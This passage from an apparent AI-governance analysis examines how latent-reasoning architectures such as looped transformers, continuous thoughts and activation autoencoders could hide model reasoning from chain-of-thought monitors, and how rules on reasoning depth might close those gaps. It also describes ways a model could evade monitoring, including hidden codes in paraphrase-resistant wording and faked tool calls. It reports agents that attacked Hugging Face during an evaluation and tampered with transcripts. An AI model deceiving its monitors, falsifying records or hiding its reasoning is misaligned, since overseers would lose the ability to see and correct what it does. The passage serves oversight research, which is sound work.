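The ban on reinterpretation has to account for an existing technique that translates activations into English and back. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation vector in up to about 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor, estimates the original vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the English description replaces the compressed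 list of numbers that an ordinary autoencoder would pass between its two halves.

Anthropic built these systems to inspect its models, and the descriptions contain real information. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, the description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations, which steered it away from its planned rhyme about half the time. But the descriptions can also include false details, such as a historical source that the text never mentions.

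Nothing in the training target requires the descriptions to be readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept them in clear English by first training the verbaliser on summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising drift during later training. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers think enough training would probably produce a private code, though they have not seen this since adding the summaries. Longer training may cause problems before that point. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that every measure of usefulness improved early in training, but extended training could worsen results on some auditing tasks.

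A developer could use such a system to disguise reasoning in vectors as text, which the ban on reinterpretation is meant to prevent. In Redwood Research's example, a verbaliser translates the model's final vector into a block of text after each run, and a reconstructor turns the text back into a vector for the next run. The developer trains the whole system to get correct answers. Every step takes in English and puts out English, so the system seems to have low depth. But if the blocks of text are long enough to reproduce the vectors almost perfectly, the model is still reasoning in vectors. The developer could remove the translation to save time, and the answers would hardly change.

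A block of only 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of text, could hold an exact copy of the final vector in Gemma 3 1B. The vector has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits in total, and each token can carry at most 18 bits because the vocabulary has 262,144 tokens. Existing autoencoders fall well short of an exact copy, since the versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

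Under Redwood Research's conditions, the scheme fails because its training directly rewards the tokens for predicting a model's internal state. The tokens come to represent that state, whatever they seem to mean in English. A rule based only on the finished text might allow the scheme. The condition is still somewhat vague, because Redwood Research excludes autoencoders that training has "strongly optimized" to encode activations without setting a threshold for "strongly". It does not object to developers using an autoencoder only to inspect a model.

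The same problem arises with images. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (2026) describes a component inserted between two parts of a small language model that turns the activation at each token into 1,024 pixel values, each with 32 possible levels. Together these can hold 5,120 bits, more than 280 times as much as one Gemma token. The researchers trained the component with pictures of concepts, such as a ram, and examined whether the pixels carried information beyond what the pictures were meant to show. Images count as readable media, so a rule could exclude a hidden channel of this kind only by considering how developers had trained it.

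### Alternative definitions

Redwood Research considers four other requirements, which a rule could add to its conditions or in some cases use in their place.

One option is to count any point in the model as readable if only a few bits pass through it at each step, whatever they mean. A token from Gemma's vocabulary carries at most 18 bits, about a thousandth of what the 1B model's final vector can hold. Officials could apply this limit before training, and it requires less judgement about training methods than the other options. It would catch continuous thoughts and diffusion models that write thousands of tokens at once, including some NL-rooted models. It would miss invented tokens, which carry few bits but need not mean anything to people. Redwood Research thinks this gap might be tolerable, because developers may find continuous thoughts worth using at a smaller scale of training than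 invented tokens.

The KV cache also creates a loophole in the limit. A model could do a lot of computation in one forward pass, store thousands of bits in the cache, and then read them out over the next several thousand passes. Each pass would stay within the limit. The rule couldn't ban caching, which every ordinary model uses, so it would need a further restriction, such as a cap on how much more computation one token may take than the average. Robots that have to react in real time might need exemptions from such a cap. A tight limit could also backfire by encouraging models to hide more information in each token, although Redwood Research is unsure how strong this argument is.

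The definition could instead rely on the ban on backpropagation alone. An output of any form or size would then count as readable as long as no correction had passed back through it in training. This would catch continuous thoughts trained in the usual way, and officials could check it in advance from the training recipe. It would miss vectors trained by some other procedure. If future training methods differ from backpropagation, officials would have to decide whether each one was close enough to fall under the ban. Redwood Research would keep the ban as one part of a definition, but doubts that it would do much to make continuous thoughts less attractive, since they might outperform text even without backpropagation through many steps.

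A rule could instead require the chain of thought to remain legible, grammatical language. This would catch garbled text but miss fluent text that misrepresents the model's reasoning. A stricter version would also require good reason to believe that the text represents the reasoning accurately, which would be much harder to judge. Nobody could tell before training whether a model would comply with either version, because no known method guarantees that a model will keep reasoning in English.

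A legibility requirement would also encourage companies to train the chain of thought to look clean, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. Gentle pressure toward legibility may be justified if models drift away from English mostly by accident and a small correction is enough to prevent this. Redwood Research leans against the requirement, but not strongly.

The last option is to require a model to behave the same when another program paraphrases each step of its reasoning as the model produces it. A strong version would also remove content that has no clear meaning to people, for example by replacing an unexplained 20-digit number with a random one. If the model still performed as well, it would be unlikely to depend on a code hidden in its choice of words.

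The paraphrase requirement would miss codes that depend on meaning. A developer could train a small network to turn activations into sentences whose content survived rewording but had nothing to do with what the model was working out. The requirement could also miss a model that used a hidden code only rarely, such as when copying itself out of its developer's servers. Officials could not apply the test before training, and running it all the time would take a lot of compute because each rewrite invalidates part of the KV cache. Choosing a paraphraser is also difficult, because a weak model might miss something important and a copy of the model under test might help it hide its reasoning.

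Only the legibility and paraphrase requirements deal with text that training has made unreadable, and officials can't apply either until a model exists. They can apply the limit on bits and the ban on backpropagation before then, but those two rules would allow a chain of thought that nobody could understand.

### When the chain of thought becomes garbled

Redwood Research's conditions have the same limitation. Suppose reinforcement learning gradually turned the reference model's chain of thought into text that no person could follow. The tokens would still be NL-rooted, because the model began by imitating human text and nobody had added new tokens or redirected the old ones. The model's NLS depth would remain 5,160.

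The problem could also build up across generations of models. The conditions accept text from NL-rooted nodes as training material, so a developer could train a new model on the garbled reasoning of an old one, and the new model would qualify too. Redwood Research acknowledges that this might make some of the "human-understandable media" in its definition hard to understand. It asks companies to disclose when they train a model on the output of one with a high NLS depth, because a shallower model might learn skills it could not have developed on its own, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought.

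Redwood Research accepted this outcome so that people could settle the measure before training. Legibility is also harder to define and measure than depth. Redwood suspects that researchers can more easily keep reasoning legible and honest if models still have to do their long reasoning in text.

The objection is that a rule meant to keep reasoning readable would do nothing when the reasoning became unreadable. People would understand garbled text no better than vectors, yet only the vectors would count as hidden reasoning. Under Google DeepMind's tests, a chain of thought that nobody could use to answer questions would no longer count as a readable point, and the reference model's depth would rise from 5,160 to about 10 million. The objection is less serious for Redwood Research's intended purpose, since a company that reports its model's depth can report legibility separately. But a halt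 that depended on NLS depth alone would never apply to a model whose reasoning had become garbled text.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether training makes chains of thought unreadable. The evidence so far, much of it indirect, suggests that it mostly doesn't. In 2025, Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reported that the reasoning of every model whose text was visible looked close to human reasoning, apart from oddities such as switches between languages. Anthropic's researchers also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed no worse after they trained it to use paraphrased versions of its reasoning. OpenAI's o3 is an exception because its reasoning uses unusual vocabulary.

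A similar result exists for a much stronger model. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, describes training a base model on either the original reasoning or a paraphrase of it. The two versions performed about equally well, which suggests that a model needs little from the exact wording to learn the tasks. This is weaker evidence about how the original model reasons, since a model trained on paraphrases may work differently from the one that wrote the original text.

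von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested the effect more directly by changing a model's reasoning while it was still working. They used nine open models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and more than 1,100 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all the models could normally solve. At one of five points in the chain of thought, they made one of seven changes, such as inserting a false fact, scrambling a step with random characters or paraphrasing everything written so far. The model then continued from the altered text, eight times for each change.

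The models still reached the right answer in most cases. After a false fact or an irrelevant passage, they often wrote something like "Wait" and returned to the problem. Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it was one of the mildest changes. A manual check of 100 paraphrases was meant to confirm that they kept the meaning. Paraphrasing also shortened the reasoning in seven of the nine models, by an average of 22% to 62%.

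Von Recum and colleagues explained that loss by the paraphrases' removal of expressions of doubt. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before, compared with about 7% in the paraphrased text. The models then copied the more confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of the sentences they went on to write, and checked their work less. On the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised the share of problems that models usually got right by about 3 percentage points. Expressions of doubt are readable, so a model that needs them is not relying on information hidden in the wording.

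However, the experiment can't rule out hidden codes. The researchers paraphrased each chain only once, and the model then continued in its own words. Redwood Research points out that with only occasional paraphrasing, a model could reason in a hidden code between rewrites and then state the result in plain language. Every model could also already solve the problems used, and a code might matter more on harder tasks. The largest models in the study were far smaller than frontier models.

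There is even less evidence on whether people can follow the newest models' reasoning. Ronacher (2026), a software developer, remarked in August that the reasoning of open models can be long and confusing, but this is a casual observation, and confusing text may still use words in their normal sense. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI reported substantially lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra than for its earlier models. The cause is unclear, but Redwood thinks greater depth may have contributed. If so, some of the reasoning may be missing from the text rather than garbled in it.

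On this evidence, garbled reasoning is more a possible future problem than a present one, so Redwood Research's choice is reasonable for a decision taken before training. A stopping rule meant to cover garbling too would need a separate check on the trained model. A simple paraphrase test would be a poor trigger, because it could halt a model that had only lost its habit of writing "Wait". Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a fairer comparison, in which researchers first train the model a little on both the original and the paraphrased reasoning, so that an unfamiliar style is less likely to lower its score.

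## Do looped transformers and other recurrent models cross the line?

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. Its tokens are still ordinary text and can meet Redwood Research's conditions as easily as any other model's, but it can compute more between tokens. Other recurrent models run each layer once per token but carry a hidden state from one token to the next. Some of these models are no deeper than ordinary transformers, although both kinds look like obvious targets for a rule against latent reasoning.

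### How a looped transformer works

Researchers have studied looped transformers since at least 2018. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) took the idea further than most by training Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, to run its central layers dozens of times.

Huginn has only eight layers, in three groups. Two opening layers (P) turn the text into vectors, four core layers (R) form the loop, and two closing layers (C) turn the result into probabilities for the next token. The core starts from random numbers. On each loop it takes in its own previous result together with the output of the opening layers, so the original text remains available however long the loop runs. For a text x and r loops, the calculation is:

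e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)) for i = 1 to r

probabilities = C(s_r)

Here s_0 is the random starting state. The model runs 2 + 4r + 2 layers for each token, which comes to 132 when r is 32.

During training, the software chose the number of loops at random. The average was 32, but most draws were lower and a few were much higher. To save memory, the researchers sent the correction signal back through only the last eight loops. They trained the model on about 800 billion tokens, including a large share of code and mathematics, using the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

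Two earlier attempts at this training run failed. In the first, the internal state became the same for every token. In the second, the model learned early on to ignore the result of the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. A depth calculation would give the second model almost the same score as the successful one, because depth measures how much serial computation an architecture allows, not how much the model uses.

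### What extra loops do for accuracy

Geiping and colleagues tested the finished model at several loop counts. The table gives its accuracy on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Guessing would score 25% on each. The depths come from Redwood Research's approximate formula at Huginn's training context of 4,096 tokens, and exclude a small step that joins the two inputs at the start of each loop.

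| Loops | Layers run per token | Approximate depth | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 650 | 34.9% | 24.1% | 29.3% |
| 4 | 20 | 1,600 | 57.2% | 23.0% | 36.1% |
| 8 | 36 | 2,900 | 66.1% | 32.5% | 45.1% |
| 16 | 68 | 5,500 | 68.4% | 34.4% | 48.7% |
| 32 | 132 | 10,700 | 69.9% | 38.2% | 65.2% |

The effect was largest in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model solved none with one loop and between 35% and 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strict the scoring was about answer format. The prompt included worked solutions and the model could write out its own working, so looping added to its chain of thought rather than replacing it.

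The scores for one loop exaggerate the benefit of looping, because the model had rarely been trained to stop so early. Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that always ran the core once. After 180 billion tokens each, this model scored about 2% on GSM8K and the looped model about 10%. This comparison is fairer, but the looped model did far more computation per token. The result shows that extra computation helps, but not whether loops are better than additional layers.

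The number of useful loops depends on the task. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no examples, after about 20 when it contained one, and after about 32 when it contained 25 or more. Geiping and colleagues also report that performance on HellaSwag is close to its peak after eight loops, although the scores in their results table keep rising well beyond that.

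### Two loops or twice as many layers

If the 60-layer reference model runs all its layers twice before each token, its depth doubles from 5,160 to 10,320, the same depth as a model with 120 different layers. A rule against looping would forbid the looped model and allow the 120-layer one, though both can do the same number of steps in a row.

Such a rule could also forbid a model that is no deeper than those already in use. A model that runs 30 layers twice has a depth of 5,160, the same as the reference model. Many designs repeat only some of their layers. If the reference model ran its middle 30 layers twice and the rest once, it would run 90 layers, counting repeats, and have a depth of 7,740.

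In a September 2026 article, Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, explains why developers choose loops. He describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs 22 layers twice. It needs about as much computation as a model with 44 separate layers, and its KV cache is just as large, but it stores only 22 layers' worth of weights. A recent comparison called SMELT matched looped and conventional models for computation, parameters and cache size. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. A press article, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...* (Kahn, 2026), cites much higher savings of 50% to 90% but doesn't name the studies. Even the smaller savings would interest a company that spends billions on training.

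At equal depth, a looped model may be slightly less worrying than a conventional one. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, guesses that 32 layers run twice would be a little easier to monitor than 64 different layers, because reusing the weights limits what the model can compute. A commenter on the post who had worked with Huginn suggested that the core's state may also stay closer to human concepts, because the final layers must be able to turn it into words after any number of loops. There is little evidence for either idea. Geiping and colleagues plotted how Huginn's internal state changed from loop to loop and found that for many tokens it settled at a fixed point, while for some it circled or drifted steadily in one direction. The researchers could only suggest what these patterns were for.

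Depth is therefore a better trigger than looping. But looping makes it easy to add depth quickly. Redwood Research estimates that the depth of ordinary transformers will grow about 22% a year if present trends continue, doubling in three to four years. A developer can get the same increase by running the layers a second time.

### A loop count can change after training

A conventional transformer has a fixed number of layers, so to make it deeper, a developer has to add layers and train them. Huginn's operator can change the depth by entering a different loop count. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), which presents another looped design, lists as an advantage that an operator can raise the loop count without adding parameters or lengthening the text.

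A rule that officials apply before training could miss later increases in the loop count. Officials could approve a model that runs two loops, and a month later its developer could switch to 20 without changing any weights. This would raise the reference model's depth from 10,320 to 103,200. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compared the loop count to a dial that a company might set low at first and turn up later, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. He asked whether a little more training would be enough to make the extra loops useful.

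Geiping and colleagues also added a stopping test that lets the number of loops vary. It compares the predicted probabilities after successive loops and ends the looping once they barely change. With this test, Huginn used on average 3.5 more loops for questions about moral scenarios than for school mathematics. Stopping early hardly affected its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10 (5.56, compared with 5.63 when it always ran the full number of loops). Because the depth of such a model varies, an inspector who looked only at the average could miss the cases where it reasons longest.

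Redwood Research would want to know both the greatest depth a model reaches in practice and the greatest depth at which it could readily run and still perform well. A halt should probably use the second figure, since a company could otherwise get approval at one setting and then use another. That figure is hard to find because extra loops don't always add useful depth. An operator could set Huginn to run 10,000 loops, but any loops after its state had settled would do nothing.

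A model's training gives some indication of how many loops it can use. Huginn could use many because it was trained with widely varying loop counts. A model trained with only two loops may gain little from a third. Nanbeige's developers found that further loops brought small improvements but made training slower and less stable, so they stayed with two. Raschka also describes Ouro, a ByteDance model that runs its 48 layers four times. These examples suggest that adding loops does not always benefit developers, but these models are all small, and nobody has published a similar test on a frontier model. A cautious rule would base the limit on the highest loop count used in training and treat any later increase as a new model that needs approval.

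### When loops share a cache

The analysis so far assumes that each token's loops are a separate piece of hidden computation, which is true only if the KV cache keeps the loops apart. In an ordinary transformer, the cache cannot carry information from a higher layer back to a lower one. A looped transformer with a separate cache for every loop has the same restriction. On a token's fifth loop, for example, the model reads only what it stored on the fifth loop of earlier tokens.

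Keeping separate caches takes a lot of memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that the cache for the looped layers grows in proportion to the loop count. At 32 loops, Huginn's cache is as large as a 132-layer model's. Geiping and colleagues reduced it by giving the core a fixed number of slots and overwriting the oldest. With four slots, loop 5 reuses loop 1's slot, and the cache shrinks to the size of a 20-layer model's.

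This change lets results from late loops reach the early loops for the next token. When Huginn finishes a token, the four slots hold what loops 29 to 32 stored. On the first loop for the next token, the model reads the result that loop 29 stored in the first slot for the previous token. It can process this result for another 28 loops and store the new result in the same slot for the token after that. The hidden computation thus continues from token to token without passing through the text.

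Each new token adds 28 loops, or 112 layers, to the longest hidden path, which increases the path's depth by about 9,000. After 1,000 tokens, the path's depth is about 9 million, although no single token has a depth above 10,700. The model still has to write tokens to keep going, but they could be filler unrelated to what it is working out.

Cached values from different loops fit together because the same weights produce all of them, so Huginn could share its cache without special training. With four slots it scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.63 normally. MT-Bench tests conversation, so this result is probably weak evidence about long calculations. Nanbeige's developers also tried sharing the cache between passes. According to Raschka, this halved the cache's size but made the model worse, and they released the version with separate caches. Sharing therefore worsens performance in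 at least some designs, but the saving in memory will tempt developers, especially if they use many loops.

Geiping and colleagues also tried linking tokens more directly. The core normally starts each token from random numbers, but they started it from the previous token's final state instead. This saved one or two loops per token on average and connected all of the model's loops, from the first token to the last, in one hidden chain. The reduction in loops was modest, perhaps because Huginn wasn't trained to work this way.

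Nobody has shown that a model uses either path for long hidden reasoning. A depth limit would still count both paths, because it covers what an architecture permits. A limit on loops per token would miss them, as would any depth measure that covers only one token. A rule needs to measure depth along the longest hidden path through a complete answer, and developers would have to disclose how their models store and reuse cached values.

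### Recurrence along the text

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and update a hidden state as they go. They can pass information along the text indefinitely without writing anything. In one of these networks, a hidden path can go up to the next layer or along to the next token, but never back down to a lower layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to compare how depth grows in the two designs. For L layers, T tokens and a width of D, they give:

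Transformer: O(L(log T + log D))

Recurrent network: O((L + T) log D)

The O means that the formulas show how depth grows and leave out constant factors. In the recurrent network's formula, T appears outside the logarithm. With the reference model's dimensions (60 layers, 131,072 tokens and a width of 8,192), the first formula gives 60 × (17 + 13) = 1,800, and the second gives 131,132 × 13, or about 1.7 million. Doubling the length of the text adds 60 to the first figure and almost doubles the second.

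This suggests that a rule should forbid recurrent models, but some of them have a shortcut. Mamba's update is linear. For one number h in the hidden state, it has the form:

h_t = a_t × h_(t−1) + b_t

The values a_t and b_t depend on the layer's current input but not on the state itself, so the software can work them out for every token at once. It can then merge steps. Two updates in a row give:

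h_2 = (a_2 × a_1) × h_0 + (a_2 × b_1 + b_2)

Two consecutive steps combine into one update of the same form. A circuit can therefore merge the steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, just as it would add a long list of numbers. For 131,072 tokens, it needs 17 rounds of merging instead of 131,072 sequential steps.

In a traditional recurrent network, the update also applies a nonlinear function to the old state, and no known method merges two such updates into one. Such a method probably doesn't exist. If complexity theorists are right about the limits of shallow circuits, no shallow circuit can reproduce every network of this kind when the state stores enough digits.

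DeltaNet models fall between Mamba and ordinary transformers on one side and traditional recurrent networks on the other. Their state is a table of numbers, and each token can revise an existing entry instead of only fading it and adding to it. The update is still linear in the state, so the steps can be merged, but each merger requires multiplying two tables. If the tables are 128 numbers wide, a merger has a depth of about 8, so 17 rounds of mergers have a depth of roughly 136, compared with 86 for a whole layer of the reference model.

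Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses layers of this type. Redwood Research finds that Kimi-K3 has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers. It considers this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than reaching the same depth by stacking layers. It classes both DeltaNet and Mamba as moderate increases in depth.

We can judge a model by a parallel calculation that nobody runs, because if a shallow circuit gives the same outputs, the model cannot solve a problem that needs a deep one, however many steps its software takes. This reasoning applies only while the update remains linear. If a developer let the state of a high layer influence a lower layer at the next token, the steps would no longer merge into a shallow circuit, and depth would again grow with the length of the text. A rule that named "recurrent models" would put this design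 and Mamba in the same category.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These questions became urgent on 1 September 2026, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. According to Hashim, the claim came from one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The Information compared the technique with that of Geiping and colleagues, and reported that OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

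Several AI safety researchers reacted with alarm. Greenblatt wrote that the report, if accurate, might describe "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, told Kahn the move was "potentially reckless". In July, OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to find out what happened.

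That incident also affected estimates of how much hidden reasoning would be dangerous. The agents had tampered with their transcripts and faked calls to software tools. Greenblatt argued that agents capable of long latent reasoning could have built a much more convincing false record. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* adds that a model would need only enough hidden reasoning to fake some tool calls, not to plan a whole escape. The faked calls could then give it more room to think unobserved.

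Many of the critics worried more about what would come next than about Astra itself. Kahn reports fears that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability and said this would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

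OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the "computation graph" for the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He also said chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture changes. He did not deny that Astra used loops. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

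The statement is reassuring if it means what it seems to. If GPT-4 had the same depth as the reference model, Astra's would be at most 10,320, far below that of a model that reasons in vectors for thousands of steps. The forum post takes this view, with a guess that Astra runs three or four loops. But Pachocki did not say whether his figure covers one token or a complete answer, how far operators could raise the loop count, or whether the loops share a cache. If they do share one, a low depth for each token does not limit the depth of the whole answer.

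OpenAI reported a drop in monitorability when it released Astra. Redwood Research calls the drop substantial and suspects that greater depth contributed. Raschka calls it a slight regression from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and associates it mostly with shorter, less informative chains of thought.

Raschka doubts that looping is to blame. He thinks a looped transformer is much like a bigger model with shared weights, and that better models need fewer written steps because they make fewer mistakes. He points out that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and that nobody seems to think this makes Sol much less interpretable. He sees no strong evidence that looped models produce misleading chains of thought more often than others.

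His comparison is a good argument against singling out loops, but a weaker argument that extra depth is harmless. A bigger model may also do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it, and a monitor has less to read when the text is short, whatever the reason. The published evidence cannot separate the effect of Astra's architecture from the effects of its training and general ability. To separate them, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a version that had the same training but no loops. Astra's strong results on calculations without a chain of thought have added to the suspicion, but they do not reveal its design.

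Pachocki's statement about depth and OpenAI's finding that monitorability fell are on record, but OpenAI has not confirmed that the model uses loops. That claim rests on The Information's anonymous source. About a week after the release, Raschka considered it highly likely but unconfirmed, and noted that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. The number of loops, how the cache works and GPT-4's depth remain unknown outside the company.

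### How each definition would have ruled

The table applies five possible rules to the models in this section. The two depth limits apply to the length of the longest hidden path through a complete answer. No such rule was in force when OpenAI released Astra.

| Rule | Reference model, two loops | Huginn with a shared cache | Kimi-K3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on reusing layers | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Forbids, if the press report is right |
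| Ban on all recurrence | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids, if the press report is right |
| Depth limit at the loop count in use | Same result as for 120 layers | Forbids, except for short answers | Same result as for a somewhat deeper transformer | Allows, if the limit is at least twice GPT-4's depth and Pachocki's figure covers complete answers |
| Depth limit at the highest useful loop count | Depends on the training | Forbids, except for short answers | Same as above | Unknown |
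| Minimum monitorability in tests | Unknown before training | Unknown without tests | Unknown without tests | Depends on the pass mark |

The bans are simple, but they give poor results. They would stop the reference model with two loops but allow a conventional model of equal depth. The wider ban would also cover Kimi-K3 because of an increase that Redwood Research considers moderate. In Astra's case, officials would have had to rely on one anonymous source or demand the design from OpenAI.

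The choice of readable points usually makes little difference for looped transformers, because the loops run between tokens and nearly every definition counts them as hidden. One exception is the proposal to treat any output as readable if no correction passed back through it in training. Suppose a developer always trained a model like Huginn with 32 loops, but sent the correction back through only the last eight. Under this proposal, the results of the first 24 loops would count as readable, though nobody could read them, and the longest hidden path for one token would fall from 132 layers to 36.

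Google DeepMind's question test could leave a similar loophole. Huginn's closing layers can turn the state after any loop into a prediction of the next token, and a developer might present these predictions as readable steps. If a regulator accepted them, the measured depth would drop to that of a single loop, however many the model ran. Redwood Research's conditions would not count the predictions as readable steps, because the model passes the full vector to the next loop, not the predicted token.

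Of these rules, a limit on depth, measured at the highest useful loop count, tracks the danger most closely. It would treat two loops the same as twice as many layers, count a shared cache in full and exempt models such as Mamba that have a shallow equivalent. It would also have required OpenAI to disclose much more than a one-line comparison with GPT-4, including the cache design and the range of loop counts used in training.

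## Do continuous thoughts, mixed tokens and invented tokens cross the line?

A looped transformer does extra work before each token but still has to write the token. Other designs change what the model passes from one step to the next. Some replace the written token with an internal vector, a blend of several tokens or an invented symbol. Others keep the token and send a vector along with it. In most of these designs, the hidden path grows with every step, so its length depends on how long the model reasons as well as how many layers the model has.

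### How COCONUT works

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues developed the best-known example, COCONUT (short for "chain of continuous thought"), at Meta and described it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). While reasoning, the model feeds its final vector straight back into its bottom layer instead of picking a token. A special marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to ordinary text for the answer. In most of the experiments, the researchers fixed the number of thoughts between the markers in advance.

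Hao and colleagues started with GPT-2, a small and old language model, and trained it on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the written reasoning with continuous thoughts in stages, starting with the first step, then the first two, and so on until only the answer remained. Training scored the model only on the remaining text, so the thoughts didn't have to represent the steps they replaced, as long as they helped the model predict what came next. The correction signal also flowed back through every thought, whereas a written token would have blocked it.

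This training is slow because an example with six thoughts needs seven forward passes, one after another, whereas ordinary training processes all the tokens of a text in parallel.

### What COCONUT gained and lost

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a route through linked, made-up categories. The last four rows are comparisons that help show where the gains came from.

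| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| COCONUT | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| COCONUT without the staged training | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Staged training, with fixed "pause" tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Staged training, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Internalised chain of thought | 30.0% | 98.2% |

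On GSM8K, COCONUT did worse than a written chain of thought but generated about a third as many tokens. On ProsQA, it did far better than the written chain. Hao and colleagues attribute this to search, because a continuous thought can keep several routes open while a written chain commits to one early. In one puzzle, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to one branch after its first thought, then gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch after its second.

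Models given the same staged training without continuous thoughts did almost as well on ProsQA, so most of the gain there probably came from the training. The GSM8K results are better evidence of hidden serial reasoning, because replacing the continuous thoughts with fixed pause tokens lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, even though the model had just as many extra positions to compute in.

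COCONUT also needed written reasoning to learn from. Without the staged training, it did no better than a model that answered immediately.

### Why each thought adds a whole model's depth

A continuous thought leaves the top layer and re-enters at the bottom, so the longest hidden path runs through the entire model once per thought. If the 60-layer reference model reasons this way for 1,000 steps, its depth is 1,000 × 5,160, or 5.16 million. If it writes 1,000 ordinary tokens instead, its depth is still 5,160.

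A short chain adds much less depth. COCONUT used six thoughts on GSM8K. That many would give the reference model a depth of 30,960, the same as running all its layers six times before a token. A ban on continuous thoughts would treat six thoughts the same as 1,000. A depth limit would distinguish them, but the rule would have to fix the number of thoughts, as it would a loop count.

The multiplication assumes that people cannot read the thoughts, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether they can. One way to try reading them is the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an internal vector to see which tokens it most resembles. When Hao and colleagues decoded the first thought on a maths problem, it often corresponded to intermediate values in the calculation, so some of the content is readable, though perhaps not all of it. COCONUT's thoughts would probably fail the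 Google DeepMind training test, because they were trained only to be useful. Redwood Research counts them as hidden.

### Readable text beside a hidden channel

A model can write a normal token at every step and still reason in vectors. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, a project largely from Microsoft, combine the token the model has just written with the final vector that produced it:

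next input = (W_H × h) ⊙ σ(W_G × e)

Here h is the previous final vector, e is the vector for the written token, and W_H and W_G are tables of learned weights. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The hidden vector supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each entry gets through.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, the strongest version scored 70.7% on GSM8K with the feedback on. An ordinary model trained on the same amount of text scored 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion tokens scored 70.1%. The feedback model's main training run took about 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary model's would on the same text, but the feedback added less than 1% to the computation needed to write each token. Before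 the instruction training, the feedback model tended to write shorter solutions, as one would expect if some of the reasoning had moved out of the text.

Wang and colleagues are right that the feedback does not asymptotically increase the total depth of decoding, because an ordinary model already runs one pass after another as it writes. But the feedback does increase opaque serial depth, which counts only the stretches between readable points, because the vector carries information from one pass to the next without going through a token. If the reference model wrote 2,000 perfectly readable tokens with this feedback, its opaque serial depth would be about 10 million, the same as if none of the tokens were readable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder, and suggest tools that read the hidden vectors directly.

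A rule that only required a readable token after every forward pass would therefore allow this model. The rule has to require that only the token passes from the top of the model back to the bottom.

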